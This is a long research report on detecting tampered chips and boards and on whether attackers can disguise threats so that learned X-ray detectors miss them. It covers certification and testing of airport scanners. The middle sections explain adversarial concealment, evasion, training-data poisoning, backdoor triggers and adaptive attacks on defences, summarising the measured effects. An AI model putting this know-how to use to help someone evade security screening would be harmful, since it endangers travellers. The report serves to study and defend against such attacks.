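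where c is the speed of light, Δt is the delay between the two echoes and d is the thickness of the layer. For an invented example, take a layer 1 mm thick with an index of 1.90 in the genuine chip and 2.00 in the fake. The delays are 12.7 and 13.3 trillionths of a second, a difference that the equipment can measure. But if a genuine housing is 5% thicker than the inspector assumes, its delay is also 13.3 trillionths of a second, and the calculation gives almost the same index as for the fake.

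Some researchers train models on the whole echo instead of calculating an index, treating the echo as a fingerprint of the chip. The inspector still needs echoes from chips known to be genuine. Terahertz images can also reveal a counterfeit whose case looks right but whose internal layout differs, as long as the case is plastic and the differences are larger than about a millimetre.

### What learned models have achieved

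The most readily quoted figure, 98.5%, comes from optical images. In *A Deep Learning Approach in Optical Inspection to Detect Hidden Hardware Trojans*, Kulkarni and Xu (2021) started with a public set of board images scanned at about 48 pixels per millimetre. They cut these into patches, aligned each with a defect-free template and drew extra chips into some of them with graphics software. Subtracting the template left 1,012 differences, which a person labelled as implants, manufacturing defects or normal variation. Of these, 117 were implants. They then retrained ResNet-34, a convolutional network already trained on photographs, to sort the differences into the three classes.

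They tested it on 201 differences:

| Type of difference | Number in the test | Result for the implant class |
|---|---|---|
| Implants | 24 | 21 found, 3 missed |
| Defects and normal variation | 177 | None mistaken for an implant |

The network classified 98.5% of the differences correctly but found only 87.5% of the 24 implants. A model that never reported an implant would have classified 88% of the differences correctly. Because there were so few implants, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

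The network raised no false alarms on 177 harmless differences. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a true rate of up to about 1.7% per difference could still produce none. If an ordinary board had 50 harmless differences, that rate would cause a false alarm on more than half of all boards. The implants were also drawings, so the network may have learned to recognise the editing, the same problem that CASRA raised about threats merged into baggage scans.

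Mehta and colleagues tried to produce a bill of materials automatically from microscope images of a board. A conventional program removed the green background by colour and grouped the remaining regions by colour and shape. A neural network, Mask R-CNN, needed no hand-made rules but found only capacitors, because the team had too few labelled examples to train it on chips, resistors and solder. Both methods worked in controlled conditions. The researchers say accuracy drops considerably in realistic inspections, where board colour, lighting and part density vary, but they give no figures.

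Researchers have also trained models on images of the inside of chips. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes convolutional networks that search layout images for Trojans. It also describes SEM2GDS, a two-stage system that turns electron microscope images into a chip layout, which an inspector can compare with the designer's. Getting the microscope images requires removing the chip's layers one by one, so a chip checked this way can't be used afterward.

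For X-rays, the closest results come from baggage scans, such as Bhowmik and Breckon's work on anomalous electronic items. Their network judged whole devices and their larger components, but a baggage scanner's resolution is far too coarse to check individual connections. *BeST* and the work of Fonseca and colleagues are at the right scale for chips, but they examine how well a scan can reconstruct a circuit, not whether a model can find a changed one.

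### Lessons from the pager attacks

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed 42 people and injured more than 3,500, according to *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (Sarker, Das and colleagues, 2025). The devices had reached members of the armed group Hezbollah through a supply chain that included shell companies trading under established brand names.

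Sarker and colleagues conclude that buyers need to be able to trace where devices were made and who handled them, audit their suppliers and physically inspect what arrives. Tracing also helps with inspection, because a company that can trace its devices to the manufacturer can ask for a trusted sample or design to compare them with. A buyer dealing with an unknown intermediary may have no such reference, and a sample from the same intermediary could have been tampered with too. For critical equipment, inspecting a few devices from each delivery would be a reasonable precaution even when checking them all is impractical.

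### Checking AI hardware

Accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are an obvious target because a tampered chip could let an attacker steal a model or sabotage research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for protecting the most valuable AI systems from the best-equipped states. The draft warns that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. It calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing. Organisations decide how often to inspect, and the inspection rule sets no minimum hit rate.

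Under a separate rule, organisations should test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to check that security features work, for example that the chip rejects software without a valid signature. Such a test can expose a missing or broken feature, but a chip with a dormant Trojan might pass.

Inspecting chips could also help verify international agreements on AI. If two countries agreed to limit the AI models they train, each would want to know that the other's chips report their activity accurately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking a random sample of chips, stripping and scanning them layer by layer, and checking whether each chip matches the layout the other side declared and whether that layout matches the declared circuit design.

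The designer may also be untrustworthy, in which case a chip that matches its design perfectly could still contain a backdoor. Inspectors would have to search the design itself, which image comparison cannot do. Baker and colleagues list automated checking of a scanned layout against the design among the problems that still need research. They propose saving time by scanning only the most important parts of the chip, or by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer so that several microscopes can work at once. A chip can have up to 100 layers, so the second approach could destroy 100 chips for one complete scan.

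Sampling works well only if tampering is common. If a share q of the chips is altered and inspection catches an altered chip with probability h, the chance that a random sample of k chips reveals the tampering is

1 − (1 − q·h)ᵏ

With perfect inspection (h = 1), a sample of 100 chips gives a 63% chance of finding an altered one if one chip in 100 is altered, and a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. If only one in 10,000 is altered, the sample of 300 gives a 3% chance. A destructive method could therefore expose a factory that alters many of its chips, but would probably miss a few altered chips meant for a particular customer.

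Other checks do not require looking inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access. They would confirm that the chips are present, but not that they are unaltered.

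### Why inspection is hard to scale up

Most buyers have no golden reference, because they usually have only the finished server and not the manufacturer's design files. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which concerns electrical screening of chips, warns that interpreting images without a trusted baseline is subjective and error-prone. Anomaly detectors have the same problem, because they must be trained on genuine parts. Comparing many units from the same delivery can reveal one that differs from the rest, but not a change that they all share.

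Genuine parts also differ from one another. In the test by Kulkarni and Xu, 98 of the 201 differences were normal manufacturing variation, four times the number of implants. Two transistors of the same design respond slightly differently to the same voltage. Botero and colleagues note that electrical measurements vary between factories and even within one factory, so a golden chip from a trusted factory is an imperfect reference for a chip made elsewhere.

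Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, would use that variation to detect chips swapped after they leave the factory. A small circuit can turn a chip's unique irregularities into a fingerprint that a buyer could check. The fingerprint does not show whether the factory built the right circuit, so Bellemare also proposes publishing chip designs and comparing them with microscope images of finished chips.

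When millions of parts need inspection, even small error rates and slow scans become serious problems. Mehta and colleagues estimate that for five million military aircraft boards, a one-point loss of accuracy would mean 50,000 more failures. That overstates the danger, since many of the errors would be false alarms on good boards, but false alarms are also a serious burden. If 50 of the five million boards had been tampered with and the model flagged 1% of the good ones, inspectors would face about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. X-ray CT could not cover that many boards anyway, since a single scanner taking one hour per board would need about 570 years, and one board can produce hundreds of gigabytes of data.

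A factory might inspect every board with cameras and X-ray only those the cameras flag, but the inner layers of the other boards would go unchecked. Electrical tests can partly make up for this because they examine how a board behaves, which an image cannot show. But they reveal only changes that affect what they measure, and Mehta and colleagues expect a combination of several methods to give the best protection.

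Training data may be the hardest thing to obtain. Companies rarely publish cases of tampering, so researchers have to invent their own, as Kulkarni and Xu did. In 2020 Mehta and colleagues called for a shared collection of test boards with easy, medium and hard-to-find implants, so that teams could compare their methods on the same examples. Federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their images, might make better use of the data companies already hold. It would help less with detecting tampering if none of them has more than a handful of real cases.

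## Can an adversary disguise a threat so that a model misses it?

Yes, at least when researchers test their own model. In *X-Adv*, the main public study of this for X-ray scans, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) deliberately altered packed bags. The mean average precision (mAP) of two detectors fell from above 0.9 to between 0.25 and 0.76, depending on how well the conditions suited the attack. No published study appears to have tried this on the detection software in a commercial scanner, and no real case at a checkpoint seems to be public.

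### Why a high average gives little protection

Suppose that a test set contains two kinds of threat. Kind A makes up 90% of it and kind B the other 10%. The model finds 99% of A and 59% of B, so its overall hit rate is

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 59% = 95%

This figure would hold at a checkpoint if people brought A and B in the same proportions as the test set. But someone who wants to get a threat through can choose which kind to bring:

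| Share of attackers who bring kind B | Hit rate | Threats missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the test set | 95% | 5 |
| 50% | 79% | 21 |
| 100% | 59% | 41 |

The model is equally good in all three rows. In general, the average hit rate is

H = Σ wᵢhᵢ

where hᵢ is the hit rate for kind i and wᵢ is that kind's share of all threats. The people who build the test set choose the shares for the test, but attackers choose them in practice. The only hit rate that holds whatever they choose is the lowest hᵢ, here 59%.

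Averages also give developers the wrong incentive. A supplier could raise the overall figure by 0.9 points by finding the last 1% of kind A, or by raising the hit rate for kind B from 59% to 68%. Only the second improvement would help against an attacker who brings kind B. The hit rate for B is also less certain than the rate for A, because a test with 1,000 threats would include only 100 of kind B, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

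Real detectors' scores vary this much even without an attack. One model in *X-Adv* averaged 0.74 over five kinds of blade on ordinary scans, but its scores for the individual kinds ranged from 0.41 to 0.96.

Even the lowest hᵢ covers only the threats in the test set. An attacker might bring a threat that wasn't in it, or alter a familiar threat or its surroundings so that the measured 99% no longer applies. Making such an alteration so that a model misses the threat is called adversarial concealment.

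### How adversarial examples work

Adversarial concealment is a physical form of a more general weakness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still recognise it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, express the standard definition as

F(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, F is the model, y is the correct answer and ε is a limit on the size of the change.

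Changes too small for a person to notice can have a large effect on a model's output because an image has so many pixels. A scan of 640 by 640 pixels has 409,600. If a slight change to each pixel lowered the confidence score for a knife by one millionth, the changes together would lower it by 0.41, from 0.91 to about 0.50. Random noise of the same strength would do little, since about as many pixel changes would raise the score as lower it. Real networks do not add up their inputs this simply, so this is only a rough explanation.

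An attacker at a checkpoint has to change something physical before it is scanned, because they cannot edit the image's pixels. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* cites a well-known example from outside security screening, a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made a computer vision algorithm misidentify it.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of such physical attacks and found that changes designed on a computer often lose some of their effect in the physical world. Manufacturing does not reproduce the design exactly, and the sensor's noise, angle and resolution further alter the recorded image. Physical attacks therefore usually rely on larger changes, which a person can see but may not find suspicious. This matters at a checkpoint, where a screener often looks at the same image as the software.

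### Where an attacker could intervene

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes attacks made while a model is in use, called evasion, from those made while it is being trained, called poisoning. It counts a doctored image file as evasion too, but for a scanner it makes sense to treat files separately, because altering one requires very different access from packing a bag:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
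|---|---|---|
| Evasion with a real object | The threat or its surroundings | The chance to send a bag through the scanner |
| Poisoning | Training images, their labels or the model itself | Some control over the supplier's data or software |
| Tampering with the image file | The scan, before it reaches the model | The scanner's computer or network |

Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor because none of the test images contains the trigger. The attacker may need to alter only a small share of the training data; 1% of a 50,000-scan collection would be 500 images.

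It is unclear how well defences against backdoors work. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on these defences and found that developers had almost never tested them against an attacker who knew about them. Developers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20% on the more realistic ImageNet. When the team re-ran a selection of the defences on harder images and against stealthier attacks, many did substantially worse than their developers had reported.

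Neither of the X-ray studies described below tested poisoning. Suppliers and researchers could still check where their training scans come from and who labelled them. SIXray's inspectors missed some prohibited items, probably by accident, but those errors show that wrong labels can stay in a widely used dataset until someone looks for them.

Some evidence on tampering with image files comes from factory inspection. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) describes a test with photographs of manufactured products. Three standard methods of altering the files each pushed a classifier's accuracy below 30%, while a fourth lowered it only to 84%. An attacker who can alter files has already broken into the computer system, so the main protection is ordinary computer security, such as restricting access and having the scanner digitally sign each image so that the software can detect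 changes.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker knows, controls and can try. The result of any attack experiment depends on it, so a success rate means little without one. NIST describes three levels of knowledge:

| Knowledge | What the attacker has | What a test at this level measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | The model, its settings and its training data | The worst case |
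| Partial (grey-box) | Some of these, such as the type of network or similar training images | Cases between the extremes |
| Little or none (black-box) | At most the chance to submit inputs and see the answers | The most practical attacks |

Black-box attackers often learn about a model by sending it many inputs. This is easy with an online service but much harder at a checkpoint, where each attempt requires putting a real bag through the lane and a failed one may lead to a search.

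An attacker who has no access to a model can prepare an adversarial example on another model they fully control, then use it against the first. This transfer often works because networks trained on similar images for similar tasks learn similar features. *CDUPatch* (2025) tested it on detectors that find vehicles in paired camera and infrared images. An attack prepared against one detector succeeded against three others 48% to 57% of the time. Keeping a commercial model secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

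### Harmless look-alikes

In an early X-ray test with physical objects, Durham University researchers studied false alarms rather than missed threats. For *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, they packed bags with harmless imitations that look like firearms in an X-ray image. They called these objects adversarial but had not designed them by analysing a model. The test set had 200 images with an imitation and 200 with a real threat.

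The team tested 12 versions of a detector, covering three types, two sizes and two training datasets. Their false-alarm rates were below 0.4% on ordinary test images but between 5% and 21% on images with the imitations. The version with the fewest false alarms caught only 40.5% of the real threats, while the one that caught the most, 85.5%, raised false alarms on 21% of the harmless images.

These figures don't separate the effect of the imitations from the effect of an unfamiliar scanner. The 400 images came from a scanner that had supplied neither training set. Hit rates on real threats also fell, from between 83% and 100% on familiar scanners, and the new scanner is the more likely cause of that fall. The researchers did not use it to scan bags without imitations, so the rate of false alarms from other causes is unknown. Mistaking a harmless object for a gun is also an overcautious error,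 which is weak evidence about whether someone could hide a real gun.

### The 2023 study of X-ray detectors

Liu and colleagues tested concealment directly, and presented the work at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. They first simulated the attack in existing scans from OPIXray, the dataset of blades. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector. Two of the four detectors were general designs, and the other two, DOAM and LIM, were built for X-ray images. As a control, the team also made changes of a similar kind without optimising them to mislead a model:

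| Detector | mAP without attack | mAP with the control | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| DOAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| LIM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

On average, the control lowered the score by about 9 points and the attack by 49, so ordinary clutter explains only a small part of the effect. The modules designed for X-ray images gave no clear protection. On a second dataset, HiXray, the attack lowered the score by less, about 30 points on average, and hardly affected some kinds of object.

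The team then built the attack physically and put it through a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports, producing 80 scans. This time the attacker did not know the detectors under test. The researchers had prepared the attack on a DOAM model of their own, then tried it on detectors trained on different data:

| Conditions | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.91 | 0.95 |
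| Attack simulated in the image | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Real attack, conditions best for the attacker | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Real attack, conditions slightly disturbed | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Real attack, conditions left to chance | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that physical attacks are weaker than simulated ones, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' survey. But in the best conditions the difference was negligible, and Faster R-CNN did slightly worse against the physical attack than against the simulated one. The physical attack weakened only when the conditions were less exact. A disturbance roughly halved its effect on Faster R-CNN, and leaving the conditions to chance cut the effect by about 70%. An attacker who cannot control what happens to a bag on its way through the scanner would therefore probably do much worse than the results in the best conditions suggest.

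The attack also worked on a different kind of item from the one used to prepare it. In the simulation, an attack prepared with the HiXray items lowered DOAM's score on the blades to 0.29, while one prepared with the blades themselves lowered it to 0.23.

### What the 2023 study leaves open

Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner but could not test the manufacturer's detection software, which is a trade secret. They used their own Faster R-CNN as a stand-in, and commercial detectors may be more or less robust than that model.

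The scores also do not measure how many threats would get through, because mAP falls too when a detector mislabels an item or flags something harmless, and either error could still lead an officer to search the bag. In one comparison, a version of the attack that lowered mAP to 0.23 caused 1,274 outright misses, while another that lowered it only to 0.39 caused 1,632. A more useful measure would be the share of bags containing a threat that trigger no alarm, together with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

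The sample is also small, with 80 scans, or about 20 for each of the four kinds of item. The detectors are older designs, and the study did not include YOLOv8, the newer transformers or vision-language models, some of which have since scored much higher on ordinary scans.

The most important gap in the published tests is that they left out the rest of the checkpoint. They did not use CT, combine several views, have trained operators judge the altered scans, or include the secondary search that follows an alarm. An operator might notice something odd in an image that misleads the software, or might miss it too, so the joint miss rate depends on how often both fail on the same bag.

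Three years later, Hossain and colleagues still cite the study as the evidence that X-ray detectors are vulnerable to physical attacks, which suggests that little has been published since to settle these questions. The lack of public cases is not very reassuring either, because a successfully concealed threat would have raised no alarm, and the authorities might not publicise an attempt they had caught. The US government takes the possibility seriously enough to have asked suppliers for ways to identify such techniques, according to an undated request from its Transportation Security Laboratory (TSL).

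### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence is to train the model on attacks. In adversarial training, a program searches for a change that misleads the current model, adds the changed image to the training set with its correct label, and repeats this as the model improves. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ average of [ max_{δ in S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

L is the model's error on an image x with the correct answer y. The inner part finds the change δ that increases L the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. S is the set of changes that the program considers, and the model may not be protected against changes outside S.

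Liu and colleagues tried this on the SSD detector, along with a simpler method, adding artificial patches to the training images of DOAM:

| Detector and defence | mAP on normal scans | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DOAM, no defence | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| DOAM, patches added in training | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| SSD, no defence | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| SSD, adversarial training on the same method of attack | 0.73 | 0.53 |

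Adversarial training recovered about two thirds of the loss without lowering accuracy on normal scans. This is encouraging, because NIST warns that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat. But the attacks used for training and testing came from the same method. Training the detector on another kind of attack, which makes tiny changes across the whole image, gave it little protection.

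Liu and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise altered scans. It classified only 57% to 77% of scans correctly when the alterations came from a method it had not trained on, and they conclude that it failed to generalise. However, the area under its ROC curve was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the network could separate altered scans from normal ones, but its threshold was wrong. An airport could correct the threshold if it had examples of the new attack, but it might not get them in time.

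### Several views and a second sensor

A disguise that works from one angle may fail from another. More views also help on ordinary scans, where no attacker is involved. They helped the prototype for US checkpoints, and *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2025) reports improvements of up to 24.7% for umbrellas, a difficult category.

A second view would help less against someone who prepares for both views. Suppose the model misses a disguised threat in 40% of single views. If the two views failed independently, it would miss the threat in both only 16% of the time. An attacker will try to make them fail together, and if that always worked, the miss rate would stay at 40%. CT scans from many more angles, which should make this harder, but no public test has measured by how much.

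A second sensor helps most if it depends on different physics. The low-energy and high-energy images from a baggage scanner differ little in this respect, because both come from the same beam passing through the same objects. Sensors that differ more can still fail together. In *CDUPatch*, a single attack misled detectors that combined visible light with infrared. NIST reports mixed evidence on models that combine several types of data. Some studies found that these models resisted attacks better, but in others, attacking every data type at once defeated them.

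Swabbing for traces of explosives and searching by hand do not use the image, so a disguise aimed at an image model has no direct effect on either. But these checks usually follow an alarm, so a threat that the model misses may never be checked. Random searches would catch some of these threats, but only in proportion to the share of bags searched. If the model missed 41% of a certain kind of threat and officers searched 5% of the bags it cleared, the miss rate would still be about 39%, assuming that every search found the threat.

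### Anomaly detectors as a cross-check

An anomaly detector might flag a scan as unusual even when a threat recogniser misses the threat, but it also adds false alarms. Griffin's anomaly detector flagged 18% of harmless parcels. If it were combined with a recogniser that flags 5%, the two together would flag about 22%, assuming their errors were independent (1 − 0.95 × 0.82). An airport could raise the anomaly detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then catch fewer threats.

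Nobody appears to have tested anomaly detectors for baggage against an adversary, but related work gives reason to doubt that they would withstand one. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested detectors that rebuild an image and use the errors to decide whether AI generated it. These detectors remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker did not know their training data or method. GANomaly also relies on rebuilding images, though for a different purpose. NIST says that anomaly detection models in cybersecurity must miss very little while raising very few false alarms, and that trying to do both leaves them open to attack.

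### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that others have then broken them with stronger attacks.

Most of the recent evidence comes from detectors that find people in ordinary camera images. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 13 methods of attack. Under attack, the average precision for people was 0.31 without a defence and about 0.76 with any of the best three defences. As with the two kinds of threat in the invented test set, some results were much worse than the average. The defence with the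 best average fell to 0.56 in its worst combination of detector and attack, and another that averaged 0.57 fell to 0.06.

When attackers adapted to the defences, they easily bypassed some, but others still worked fairly well. One of the most robust defences took about 30 seconds per image, ten times as long as a suitcase takes to pass through a baggage scanner. In tests with printed patterns, it also tended to mistake people for part of the attack.

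Training defences on more varied attacks helped some much more than others. On an attack missing from the training set, one defence improved from 0.04 to 0.71 after retraining, and another only from 0.18 to 0.22. *PBCAT* (2025) mixes small, strong changes with faint ones across the whole image during adversarial training, to help the detector resist attacks it was not trained on.

Another approach, called certified defence, proves mathematically that no attack can succeed within stated limits, such as the number or size of the altered areas. The two certified methods that Zheng and colleagues tested scored about 0.7, while the best uncertified ones stayed above 0.8 in the same tests. However, the certified methods offer a guarantee within those limits, which matters more against an attacker who can choose the method of attack.

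Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, designed an attack using knowledge of several defended detectors and tested it on video of two volunteers. It succeeded in 96% of images against the undefended detector and in at least 65% against each of nine defended versions. An attack counted as successful if the detector did not mark the person with enough confidence and overlap. Adversarial training did not help much in a simulated version of the test, where the trained detector's average precision under attack was 0.06. That detector had been trained on images with faint changes throughout, the same kind of training that gave the X-ray detector little protection in Liu and colleagues' study.

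### Do the camera results apply to scanners?

The percentages from the camera experiments do not apply to X-ray scans. A camera records the colours and patterns on a surface, which an attacker can change freely, whereas an X-ray image depends on everything in the beam's path, so Liu and colleagues had to develop a different method. Defences that look for unusual patterns in photographs may work better or worse on scans, but nobody seems to have compared them. Most of the camera experiments also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, which an outsider would rarely have for a commercial product.

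Other differences favour the attacker. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks weakened as the camera moved away, with the detector's average precision rising from about 0.60 at close range to 0.85 at nine metres. Distance and lighting vary far less in a scanner tunnel, so an attack that worked once might work more consistently there. However, the contents of a bag can shift, and the X-ray results became much weaker when conditions were less exact.

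A supplier that claims its software resists disguised threats should be able to say which attacks it tried, what the attackers knew about the software, and whether they could adapt to the defence. It should also report both the worst-case and average hit rates, at the same false-alarm rate.

### Millimetre-wave, terahertz and electronics inspection

At least one study has tested adversarial attacks on millimetre-wave imaging, the technique behind airport body scanners. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) used measurements from a laboratory set-up and covered ten imaging algorithms. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could hide or alter objects in the image by interfering with the signals from which the computer builds it. To the researchers' surprise, algorithms based on deep learning resisted the attacks better than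 classical ones.

The result concerns the step that forms the image, before software searches it, so it does not measure how often a body scanner's detection software would miss a threat. The test did not use an airport machine. The result also shows that replacing a learned model with conventional software would not necessarily make a scanner safer from attack.

For terahertz scans, there appears to be no published adversarial test of a learned detector.

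Electronics inspection has been tested against adversaries only indirectly. *R-HTDetector* (2022) showed that an adversary could modify a chip's design files to mislead a model that looks for hardware Trojans in them, then used adversarial training to make the model more robust. It did not use images of finished chips. Kulkarni and Xu's network detected 87.5% of implants in photographs of circuit boards, but those implants had not been chosen to mislead it. Someone who tampers with a board or chip has a strong reason to hide the change and often plenty of time to do so, so the lack of such tests is a more serious gap than it might seem.

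## Would official tests reveal such a miss?

Official tests would probably reveal such a miss only if testers tried a disguise meant to fool the learned model and recorded how the software responded. Laboratories test scanners before airports buy them, officers check that the machines work, and undercover testers try to carry simulated weapons through. These checks can expose a weak scanner or careless screening.

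| Check | What it measures | Could it reveal a disguised threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification | Hit and false-alarm rates on listed threats | Only if the laboratory includes disguised ones |
| Routine calibration | Whether the machine displays known test objects correctly | No |
| Image-quality test | Whether the images are still as good as in the laboratory | No |
| Threat image projection | Whether operators notice inserted threats | No, because it tests the operator |
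| Undercover test | Whether an item gets through the whole checkpoint | Only if testers use a disguise and log the software's marks |

### How a scanner gets approved

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the American process in *Aviation Security* (2019). TSA first writes a detection standard for a type of equipment, listing the items the machine must find, the minimum hit rate and the maximum false-alarm rate. For explosives, the standard also gives the smallest amount and the range of densities that the machine must detect. Manufacturers then build scanners or software to meet the standard.

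For a new explosive, government scientists prepare samples, scan them and map the results by density and effective atomic number. Programmers use the map to write software that recognises the material. The choice of mixtures to test depends partly on what an attacker could plausibly make, so the process already includes a simple threat model. Standards are harder to write for software that finds guns and knives by their appearance, because appearance can't be defined by ranges of density and atomic number. The result therefore depends heavily on which knives the laboratory owns.

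A new machine goes through three rounds of tests. The Transportation Security Laboratory, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), measures its hit and false-alarm rates under controlled conditions. A TSA facility then tests how reliable and easy to maintain it is, and a few airports try it in daily use.

The laboratory checks the hit rate for each category of explosive separately, so a scanner cannot make up for a weak category with a strong one, as it can in the averages in published research. The result covers only threats like the ones tested. If a machine flags 29 test items out of 29, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its hit rate for such items is at least 90%, since a machine with a lower rate would pass less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Showing a hit rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 items without a miss. Neither result would show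 how well the machine detects items altered to mislead it.

Approval is also slow. GAO found that TSA took two to seven years to turn the standards GAO reviewed into working equipment at airports. In June 2019, TSA was updating only 62% of its checkpoint X-ray machines because just one of the two manufacturers had finished testing and certification. Approved scanners in two lanes could therefore be running software that met different standards.

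### The German certification

Europe has a separate standard for APIDS, the software that marks weapons and other banned items. In November 2025 the technology centre of the German Federal Police certified Smiths Detection's version, as Dharma (2025) reports in *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints*. The centre tested it against EU APIDS Standard 1 and additional German requirements. The Netherlands had cleared the same software in October 2024, and Frankfurt Airport introduced it early in 2026.

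The German approval covers one CT scanner model, the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, in the configuration the centre certified. This limit is sensible because learned models can lose accuracy on a different scanner. It also implies that a substantially changed version would need a new approval, which agrees with what suppliers told CASRA.

Smiths Detection says it trained the software on millions of images and that the software reduces false alarms, but the announcement includes no hit rate. Certification shows only that software met a minimum rate on the items tested, so it cannot support the claim by one of the company's directors that passengers "will know with certainty that they are protected".

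The company also promotes "alarm only viewing", in which nobody looks at the images the software has cleared. A minimum hit rate acceptable for software assisting an operator may be too low for software that clears bags on its own, so regulators would need to consider the two uses separately.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The US government classifies its detection standards, including the required hit rates, and the EU keeps detailed performance requirements for screening equipment out of its published rules. They do this because an attacker could use a table of hit rates by type of threat to choose the one most likely to be missed, even though the same table would help an airport buy the best scanner.

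Keeping test objects and images secret also makes a laboratory's results for learned models more reliable. If suppliers had the images, they could train on them, and their software would score well without being any better at a checkpoint.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the claims. An airport cannot easily compare an official result with a supplier's brochure, and researchers cannot tell whether the test items resemble those in their own datasets.

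Authorities could publish, at little risk, how many items a test used, whether the threats were new to the supplier, whether any were disguised, and whether the laboratory repeated the test after the last software update. None of this would show which items get through. False-alarm rates are also less sensitive, because passengers and staff already see how often a machine stops someone.

### Scanners that get worse with use

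Certification shows how a machine performed when it was new. In 2015 and 2016 DHS took some explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in the laboratory. Some no longer met the required hit rate, false-alarm rate or both, and one trace detector's hit rate was far below the requirement, according to GAO. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and said they had since tightened it. TSA's routine checks had failed to catch the problem. The tests did not include X-ray scanners, so they do not show whether baggage scanners had deteriorated too.

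In the calibration check for one type of baggage scanner, an officer sends through a kit with objects of known density and confirms that they appear correctly on the screen. A scanner can pass this check even if its detection software finds fewer threats than it used to.

TSA officials told GAO that if one layer of security fails, they also rely on others. This is a fair defence of the checkpoint as a whole, but relying on several layers makes it more important to know how well each one works. If two layers have weakened unnoticed, the combination does not give the protection that officials expect.

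Four years later, Sherman's (2023) GAO testimony to Congress, *Aviation Security*, described partial progress. Since April 2020 TSA had required a review of each technology within 6 to 12 months of its first use, followed by periodic reviews. By May 2023 it had reported on two initial reviews and one periodic review. GAO was still concerned that TSA had no specific plans for measuring the detection performance of body scanners and CT systems, and TSA said limited resources would slow the work.

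TSA considers it impractical to test the machines with real explosives in an airport, and the larger machines are hard to move to a laboratory, so it has turned to measuring image quality. Testers scan a standard object, measure the image and compare it with images from a machine that has passed tests with live explosives. Sherman accepts this method for CT, provided that TSA clearly links the measurements to the laboratory results and knows at what image quality detection starts to decline.

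According to GAO's 2021 report *Air Cargo Security*, TSA had not met the first condition in an earlier trial of a CT scanner for air cargo. TSA relied on the manufacturer's test kit to show that the scanner worked as well in the field as in the laboratory. TSA officials said the laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but laboratory officials told GAO that they do not certify kits.

Image-quality tests are better suited to software that measures density than to machine-learning models that recognise objects. A model may depend on image features that the test object does not contain, such as the exact colours around an edge. A disguised threat can also mislead a model when the image is perfectly sharp, so even a good image-quality test would not reveal such a miss.

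### Software updates

Updates to machine-learning software are another reason to test again, because a new version may score better on average but worse on one kind of item, as happened with umbrellas in the *ALDI-ray* experiment.

In July 2020, eight months after TSA began installing its first 300 checkpoint CT scanners, it switched on a new detection algorithm for them. DHS rules required the department's test director to assess first whether the upgraded system worked in practice, but the director had not done so, according to the DHS inspector general's report *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA’s Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems* (2021).

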